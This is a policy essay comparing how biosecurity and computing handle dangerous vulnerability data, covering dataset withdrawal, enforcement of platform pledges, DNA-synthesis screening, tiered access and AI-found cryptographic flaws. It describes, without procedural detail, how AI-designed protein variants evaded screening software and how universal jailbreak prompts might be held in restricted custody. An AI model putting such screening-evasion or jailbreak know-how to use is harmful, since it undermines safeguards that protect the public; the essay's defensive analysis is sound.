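Withdrawing a dataset does not reliably stop its use once people have copies, as Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three image datasets of people. Microsoft and Duke University had withdrawn two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Both remained available through file-sharing sites or as part of other datasets, and researchers went on using them. The licences did not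 reliably control use either, because people had trained models on data meant for non-commercial research and then released the models on terms that allowed commercial use.

The publisher of LAION-5B, a huge index of images on the web, withdrew it in December 2023 after David Thiel of Stanford found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The publisher released a cleaned version the following August, but people had already trained image generators on the original and could keep sharing those models.

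These face-image cases may overstate the problem for a small, tightly gated dataset of attack prompts with few users. They probably understate it for a popular one, since prompts are short text and much easier to copy than millions of photographs. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) proposed a central public record of withdrawn datasets in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. The record would help honest researchers who don't know that a dataset has been withdrawn, but someone who wants working jailbreaks might use it to decide which datasets to track down.

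### When a pledge becomes enforceable

A researcher who could prove that HackerOne had broken its pledge might sue for breach of contract, but would first have to show that the pledge is part of the contract. HackerOne's General Terms include an entire-agreement clause, under which the written terms replace any other understanding between the parties, so it would be hard to rely on a blog post. Researchers have a better argument under their own terms, which refer to online documentation that rules out training generative models on their data. A court might still treat that documentation as a description that HackerOne can edit, rather than a binding promise.

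The second difficulty is that researchers can recover little money. HackerOne's terms limit its liability to each researcher to $1,000, as far as the law permits, and researchers give up the right to sue as a group. If, to use invented numbers, 5,000 researchers had a good claim and 2% of them sued separately and won the maximum, HackerOne would pay $100,000, probably far less than a better testing agent would be worth. The terms require researchers to sue in Delaware, and few lawyers would take a $1,000 case there, so even 2% may be too high. Customers can recover up to a year's fees, so a large customer could threaten HackerOne with a much larger loss.

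Consumer-protection law avoids some of these problems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices even where no contract exists. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to lie. A false promise not to train on researchers' exploits would probably meet this test, since many researchers would send their reports elsewhere if they knew it was false. The researchers work as independent businesses, which might complicate the case, but the FTC has protected small businesses before.

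The FTC also restricts how companies can change their promises about data they have already collected. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, with renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company had then revised its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one, which the FTC treated as unfair. By the same reasoning, a platform could announce that it will train on future reports, but it would take a legal risk if it trained on old ones without asking the people who submitted them.

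The most relevant case is that of Everalbum, a photo-storage company. It told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, and would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that both statements were false for some users, and that the company had used faces from users' photos to develop its face-recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

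The FTC has ordered similar deletions since then. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on children's data and pay $1.5 million, although that case relied on a children's privacy law rather than a broken promise. In 2023 the agency accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, of letting staff watch customers' private videos and training algorithms on videos without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

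An order to delete a model is a much larger sanction than $1,000 per researcher, because it cancels most of G, the company's gain from the breach, and adds the wasted cost of training to S, the sanction in the deterrence condition. But the order comes late. A platform could sell tests by a forbidden agent for two years before it had to delete the agent, and Everalbum paid no fine.

The FTC can also demand internal records and sworn answers, so it can see training data that outside researchers can't. But it needs a reason to start looking. NBC News reported in 2019 that Everalbum was using customers' photos to develop face recognition, almost two years before the company's settlement with the FTC. Part of the evidence was already public, because Everalbum was advertising the technology to businesses. If a platform secretly trained an agent on private exploits, journalists would have much less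 to find, and the FTC would probably learn of it only if an employee who had seen the training data came forward.

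## Biosecurity codes, vetted access and control of supply

A biologist who wants to alter a dangerous virus usually needs a grant, a secure laboratory and DNA from a commercial supplier, and the providers can refuse. A company that secretly reuses bug reports needs nothing from anyone else once it has the files. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent the theft or misuse of dangerous organisms and toxins, has involved both control over supplies and codes of conduct similar to those in computing, with very different results.

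### The Tianjin guidelines

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has no inspectors, and its members have instead spent years discussing codes of conduct for scientists. China and Pakistan proposed a draft code in 2015, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers*. They submitted a version to the treaty's review conference in 2016 and another paper in 2018, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies.

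In early 2021, IAP, Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University turned the draft into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, in contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Twenty-one scientists and governance experts from 15 countries discussed the text on 8 April and agreed on it on 26 May, which was quick given that two rival governments were following the work. IAP endorsed the guidelines in July.

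The ten guidelines cover ethics, law, responsible conduct, research participants, risk management, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Most are too vague to constrain anyone. On publication, for example, scientists and journals "should strike a balance" between maximising benefits and minimising harm. Scientists could claim to have done that whether they published everything or nothing. The guideline on risk management is firmer because it calls for institutions to set up oversight mechanisms and operating rules, and an outsider could at least check whether a university has any.

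The Tianjin guidelines are advice for people who write codes of conduct, so strictly speaking nobody can break them. The preamble only encourages scientists, institutions and governments to incorporate "elements" of them. Any sanction has to come from the university or company that adopts them.

There appears to be no public count of the institutions that use the guidelines, which are available in six languages. IAP planned to take them to the treaty's next review conference, which ended in late 2022 without formally endorsing them. The record of IAP's 2005 statement on biosecurity gives some reason for pessimism. More than 60 national academies endorsed it, yet in 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still gave the lack of commonly accepted principles as a reason for writing new ones.

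None of this shows that the guidelines have failed to change behaviour. Deliberate misuse by scientists is so rare that even an excellent code would produce no visible drop in cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious case would occur every 20 years on average without the guidelines and every 40 years with them. The chance of no serious cases in five years would be e^(−0.25), or 78%, without the guidelines and e^(−0.125), or 88%, with them. Five years with no serious cases would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the guidelines work.

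A better test would look at smaller decisions, such as whether researchers drop or redesign risky experiments. In the 2000s Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando ran seminars with life scientists in more than a dozen countries and found that few had thought about how others might misuse their work. Someone could repeat the seminars at universities that have adopted the guidelines and at similar ones that haven't. Counting training courses would be easier but less informative, since people can remember everything in a course and still make the same decisions. When researchers showed software developers a professional code, it made little or no difference to the developers' decisions.

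### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

Funders and journals have more power over biologists than the people who draft codes do. The best-known attempt to use that power began in late 2011, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

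In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The committee couldn't compel anyone. The journals were willing to consider redaction, but *Science* wanted the government to first create a way to give the missing details to scientists who genuinely needed them.

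Nobody managed to create a system in time for sharing the redacted details with vetted researchers. It would have needed an organisation to hold the details, rules on who qualified, and a way to deal with export-control and freedom-of-information laws. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that this couldn't be done quickly and favoured publishing in full after a delay. Redaction was also late, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues already had copies of the papers.

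In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Supporters argued that knowing the mutations could help surveillance teams recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and Fouchier had clarified that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper revealed too much. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which he did under protest, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

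During the dispute over publication, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted until January 2013, when they ended it themselves, though laboratories with US funding had to wait for new American rules. As far as anyone knows, the researchers kept to the pause. This is probably the best example in biosecurity of a voluntary promise that held, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, the researchers knew one another, and anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. They also had a lot to gain from looking responsible while governments were deciding how strictly to regulate them.

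A similar pause on looking for jailbreaks seems unlikely, because thousands of people can do that at home and many of them don't want to publish in a journal.

### US funding rules since 2012

H5N1 led the United States to formalise its oversight of dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could also use to cause harm. A policy of March 2012 covered 15 organisms and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Officials stopped funding some work on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014, then allowed it again under a new review process in 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it. Funding rules have real force, but a government can change its own rules about as easily as a company can change its disclosure policy.

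The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is much stricter than the rules that followed the H5N1 dispute. Earlier frameworks used a limited list of pathogens, while this one considers the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the University of Colorado Boulder's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research* summarises as work with a biological agent that is likely enough to produce one of several listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making the agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. Both ferret studies had American funding, and the same proposals would almost certainly be ineligible today.

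The process still starts with the researcher. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, principal investigators must keep checking whether their own work falls under the policy, and a new government board then reviews proposals that might. If an investigator overlooks or ignores the danger, the proposal may never reach the board. The penalties give universities a reason to check too. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the policy, reports that violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

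Broad rules also catch harmless work. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function concerns, and Huxiu reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remain on hold under the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter regulation, thinks the rules could prove too loose or too strict because so much is uncertain. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes they are meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. That seems too harsh, since the policy exempts essential medical products and countermeasures, but cautious university lawyers could still discourage this research even if no one intends it.

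Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance, and CIDRAP reported a planned start in mid-November 2026. The ban covers only federally supported work. A group of officials will consider whether to extend controls to private research, a step that would probably need a new law.

A separate proposal on everyday laboratory safety, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace nearly 50-year-old guidelines on genetic engineering with a policy covering all biohazards. It would also strengthen the committees that review such work at each institution. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, took comments until 19 October. AI security has no similar network of local committees.

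### Testing the DNA screeners

Many biologists order DNA online by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Careful companies first screen orders with software that looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software misses one, the last check may be the company's knowledge of its customer.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could get a toxin past this check. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used protein-design software to change the sequences of known dangerous proteins in ways that might keep their function, much as a paraphrase changes the words of a sentence but keeps its meaning. They then gave the sequences to companies that make DNA or screen orders, to find out how many the screening software would flag. The work became known as the Paraphrase Project.

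Accounts of the first results differ. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that nearly all the sequences passed screening at four companies. The team's own preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports only that some of the tools couldn't reliably detect such sequences. The accounts may describe different stages. The first trial used a single toxin. According to heise online's *Study*, the full study tested more than 75,000 variants of several dangerous proteins on four commercial screening systems.

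After the makers updated their software, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated as more likely to work. This is a large improvement, but nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. One tool may also have done worse than the average, and the figure covers only the design methods the team tried. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that don't exist yet.

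### A repair borrowed from software

The team handled the weakness much as security researchers handle a zero-day. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, who pointed the group to the emergency-response teams that coordinate software repairs. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group then worked confidentially with its partners for ten months and delayed public disclosure until the updates were widely used.

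Jake Beal, who works on screening software at the defence contractor RTX, asked, "Who can we safely tell?" According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group decided it could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Telling such people gives away little that they couldn't find themselves, and they may be able to help with the repair. This test wouldn't suit software exploits so well, because a person who can find a bug in a few hours still gains something from receiving a finished attack.

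Ten months is also a very long embargo by software standards. Harvard researchers once estimated a rediscovery rate of 20% a year for software flaws. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a secret within ten months is about 17%. At the much higher rate suggested by the Samba maintainers' experience, it is about 75%. The rate for weaknesses in DNA screening is unknown, but someone who rediscovered this one would still have needed to order the DNA, receive it and do difficult laboratory work, whereas a stolen software exploit may work the same day. The delay was therefore less risky than it would have been for a flaw in a web server.

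### Tiered access at IBBIS

*Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the group wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The journals had faced much the same problem with H5N1 research, but this time someone built the vetted-access system that had been missing.

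The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the software. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

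A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, with non-disclosure terms, before they receive anything. Microsoft funded the system with an endowment meant to pay for storage and review permanently. If IBBIS closes, responsibility passes to another trusted organisation. The system also has provisions for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous.

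These last arrangements are better than anything in the AI companies' disclosure policies, which don't explain who would look after an exploit if the company failed. The endowment also matters, because a custodian that depended on application fees would have a reason to approve too many people, and one that needed a new grant from Microsoft every year might hesitate to refuse applicants with ties to Microsoft. IBBIS isn't entirely independent of the study, though, because one of its staff was a co-author. That presumably helps it judge how dangerous each file is, but it would be better if someone with no part in the paper also reviewed the decisions.

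Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many requests IBBIS has granted or refused. The totals would be useful and wouldn't reveal anything hazardous. The committee might be a formality if IBBIS had approved every applicant, while few researchers could reproduce the paper if it had approved almost nobody. The size of the endowment also appears to be unpublished.

Once an approved researcher has the files, the controls have the same limits as any other non-disclosure agreement or dataset licence. Vetting mainly reduces the number of people who could leak them. It does little to stop an applicant with an impressive career and bad intentions, as Peter Williams's theft of exploits showed.

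In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose the same approach, with tiers of access, for software that designs proteins and genomes. They argue that managed access keeps out people with no legitimate purpose and also gives the provider a basis for overseeing how approved users behave. Such oversight requires the provider to run the tool itself rather than let users download a copy.

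### The law on DNA screening in 2026

DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, showing that a determined group might not need to steal a virus from a laboratory. By the middle of the decade, private developers had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The larger companies formed a consortium with a shared screening protocol.

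A company that keeps its promise to screen pays for software and for staff to follow up alerts, and it annoys some honest customers. A competitor that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. A voluntary code in this market puts the companies that follow it at a disadvantage, which helps explain why several major manufacturers now want the law to require screening.

The US government first used its own spending. Its 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, so grant recipients had to buy from suppliers that followed the rules. The executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

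| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that screening works | Mainly the supplier's own statement | The standards agency NIST verifies screeners and tests them with simulated attacks |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Covered their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

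Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, and institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers on that list. The requirements take effect in stages and should be fully in force by October 2027.

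A university that ignores the rule can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year in federal life-science grants and saves $50,000 by using a cheaper, unapproved supplier (both figures are invented). Losing all its grants for five years would cost it $500 million. Under the deterrence condition, a chance of punishment above 1 in 10,000 would make the expected loss larger than the saving. Few promises about vulnerability data are backed by a comparable penalty.

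The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal grants, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that companies will screen every customer anyway, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later president could rewrite it.

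Only Congress can extend the rule to the entire US market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking it to do so, announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). One Senate bill would require every provider that sells to US customers to screen its orders and submit to audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants sponsors to combine this kind of bill with a similar House bill early in the next Congress. As of November, neither chamber's bill had become law.

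The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Britain and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This is plausible for big exporters, but the rules wouldn't affect a small foreign company that sells only in its own country.

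Even good enforcement has to keep some things secret. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies and disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. A full public table of test failures would itself be vulnerability data, so outsiders may have to accept overall pass rates and trust the testers with the names of suppliers that failed. That is tolerable only if the testers don't work for the suppliers.

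### How far the comparison holds

For jailbreaks, the comparison depends on whether the developer hosts the model on its own computers or people have downloaded a copy.

| | Dangerous DNA | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an attacker need a supplier? | Usually | No | Yes, the developer, for every attempt | No, once they have a copy |
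| Who might notice an attempt? | The supplier or its screener | The target | The developer | Probably nobody |
| What can someone repair? | The screening software | The flaw itself | Often only part of the weakness | Nothing in existing copies |
| Is the old data still dangerous after a repair? | Yes | Not on updated machines | Perhaps, with rewording | Yes |

Screening works partly because an attempt leaves a trace. If two suspicious orders each had an independent 97% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.03², or about 99.9%. This figure is too high, because a sequence that evades the software once may well evade it again. Each flagged order also comes with a customer's name, payment and delivery address. By contrast, a person attacking a downloaded model can fail ten thousand times without anyone finding out.

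Biological and software vulnerabilities also differ in how far they can be repaired. Microsoft's partners fixed the screening software, but a toxin recipe is still dangerous in the hands of someone who can make the toxin another way. That is a good reason for IBBIS to guard its files for decades. Once a kernel bug is patched, withholding the exploit for years would mainly inconvenience defenders, so for ordinary software, the short disclosure deadlines that security researchers already use are a better model than anything in biology.

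A universal jailbreak that nobody can fully block is more like the toxin. Its finder may need to keep the prompt restricted for years while letting other researchers check the result. An endowed custodian with tiered access, an outside committee and a plan for its own closure would suit this case well. It could release the prompt only to people who had a reason to test it. It should hold no more prompts than it needs, because the collection would attract thieves.

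Hosted models also allow control of supply. Much like a DNA company, the developer can check who its customers are, look for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can offer a model with fewer safeguards to vetted security researchers and a more cautious one to everybody else. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the customers it is checking, so the most useful part of the 2026 screening policy to copy is probably the change from suppliers' own statements to verification by NIST. An outside body could send test requests to AI companies in the same way to find out whether their checks work.

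This would not affect exploits that people already hold or models they have already downloaded. Funders also have little influence over AI security, where someone with a laptop may be able to find something dangerous in an evening. Biology's most effective rules apply to people who depend on grants or deliveries of materials, and many holders of vulnerability data don't depend on either.

Vetting would also be harder to do fairly. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which most biologists who need its files can supply because they usually work in institutions. Some of the best bug finders are self-taught and work alone, and a committee that treated a university address as proof of good character would reject them while admitting someone like Williams. A record of past reports that vendors had confirmed would be a fairer test, but newcomers could not get access until they had found a vulnerability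 without help.

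## When governments receive or control the data

A custodian such as IBBIS can refuse an applicant it doesn't trust, but it must comply with a valid court order from the country where it keeps its files. The same applies to an AI company with a collection of exploits. A published code binds at most the company that wrote it and is no defence against a subpoena or a search warrant.

Companies also give governments data voluntarily. OpenAI's disclosure policy allows this and Anthropic's doesn't mention it, but neither policy limits what an agency may do with a report. This matters most when the same agency does both defensive and offensive work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, helps protect American military and intelligence networks and also spies on foreign ones.

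In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whom to tell about three sets of cryptography findings, and the government's role in the decision grew as the findings became more dangerous.

### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most signature schemes used today. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

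The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, which is impossible in practice.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack on their scheme in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both attacks, with working code for HAWK. Anthropic made the decision itself, and it was an easy one because HAWK was only a candidate standard and had no users to protect. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack that immediately affected real systems, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

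### The lattice papers of 30 November

Four months later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on problems involving certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, before publishing, the company shared the results with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the panel concluded that the attack doesn't break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, the new methods expected to resist attacks by quantum computers.

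Anthropic still seems to have made the final decision, but the process was better than most disclosures of software flaws get. The panel published its judgement, so other cryptographers could dispute it, and a computer had checked the proofs.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. In their joint statement on the NSA's website, they did not name the companies or the algorithms, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

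Three days later Anthropic (2026) posted a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

The press has filled in some of the dates from anonymous sources. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report, Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks began in the summer and that Google, to a lesser extent, also reported fast progress. Both accounts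 could be right if the companies first reported progress and found the specific flaw later.

It would help to know whether OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's result before it started looking, because a flaw is much easier to find when you know it exists. If OpenAI hadn't heard, the flaw stayed secret for about a month before OpenAI found it independently, which would be alarming evidence of rediscovery.

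| | HAWK and weakened AES | Lattice papers | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Told before the public | HAWK's authors, the US government, industry partners, some academics | The US government and the review panel | The US government, then others including Britain's cyber agency and Cloudflare |
| When | HAWK's authors in June, the public on 28 July | Before 30 November | Undisclosed, reportedly between summer and November |
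| Who decided what to publish | Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic | The two companies, in close consultation with the US government |
| What outsiders received | Papers, and working code for HAWK | Papers, machine-checked proofs and the panel's assessment | Confirmation that weaknesses exist |

Anthropic's disclosure deadlines don't clearly apply to the secret findings, because the deadlines cover flaws in software. A mathematical weakness has no maintainer who can patch it, so everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it, which can take years.

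The companies also can't control who receives the information next. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Britain needed to know, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't bind its government. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had also received a briefing. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who wrote that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details yet.

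### How a cipher can be broken without an immediate threat

Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a point Q that the owner gets by adding a fixed point P to itself k times:

Q = kP

The number k is the private key. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to recover k from Q. Cryptographers may call the curve broken if someone finds a much faster method, even one that is still far too slow to use. The table shows how long attacks requiring different numbers of steps would take on a hypothetical machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second.

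| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |

An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would therefore technically break P-256 without threatening anyone today. But another improvement like the one the model made to the attack on the smallest version of HAWK would make it practical. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, the official reassurance is true but may not stay true for long.

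### The NSA's advice and what it gave away

The NSA addressed its 2 December advice to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include classified and military networks. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, it advised them to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise the systems that issue and check digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. It also advised them to move their web connections to the current version of the TLS protocol. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

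The guidance also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for these systems. According to Matishak and Martin, some of these methods are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. The guidance suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, and did not state that anyone had broken the unapproved methods.

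Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms on the list that the secret discovery might be an attack that runs on ordinary computers and breaks 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA can't tell people what to replace without hinting at what is weak, just as the public patch for Copy Fail let anyone try to work back to the flaw. The agency could have hidden the hint by recommending every change equally, but then a bank with thousands of systems wouldn't know where to start.

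In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that officials disclosed too little. NIST, the civilian standards agency, issued one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. He fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and knocks important systems offline. The timing added to the confusion, as Otto linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. The companies did not say the two were unrelated until 5 December.

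### The reported request to pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request and adds that it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 8 December the agency disputed these reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

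Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing models for cryptographic ability as a way to give defenders time. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This doesn't settle whether a pause took place, because a company could have stopped some of the work for a few weeks, or moved it to a small team, and still issued the same statement.

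None of these accounts mentions a legal order, though the US government does have some power to silence private cryptographers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid an inventor to publish the contents of a patent application. It used this power in 1978 against George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who wanted to patent a cipher device, and withdrew the order after academics protested. The Act doesn't cover research that nobody tries to patent. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 looks a lot like that proposal.

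A voluntary arrangement can still be hard to refuse. VandeHei, without naming his sources, writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is true, a company that wants to release its next model has a strong reason to agree to a request about cryptography, regardless of its published policy.

### Secrecy about methods and slower research

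The case for keeping the methods secret is strong. The finder of an ordinary bug can publish once most users have installed the patch, but most users will need years to upgrade their encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If someone recorded a hospital's traffic in 2025, changing the hospital's encryption in 2028 won't protect that recording. The method could therefore stay dangerous for as long as the old messages are sensitive. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work.

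These arguments support hiding how the attack works. They are weaker reasons to hide which algorithms are affected, because users need to know this to decide what to replace first. Naming the algorithms would also give attackers a hint, but Valsorda's and Schneier's posts had largely revealed it within days.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy of this kind. She calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect against it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes cautious disclosure from slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, any weakness remains, and nobody can assume that discoveries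 will stay inside one country or a few companies.

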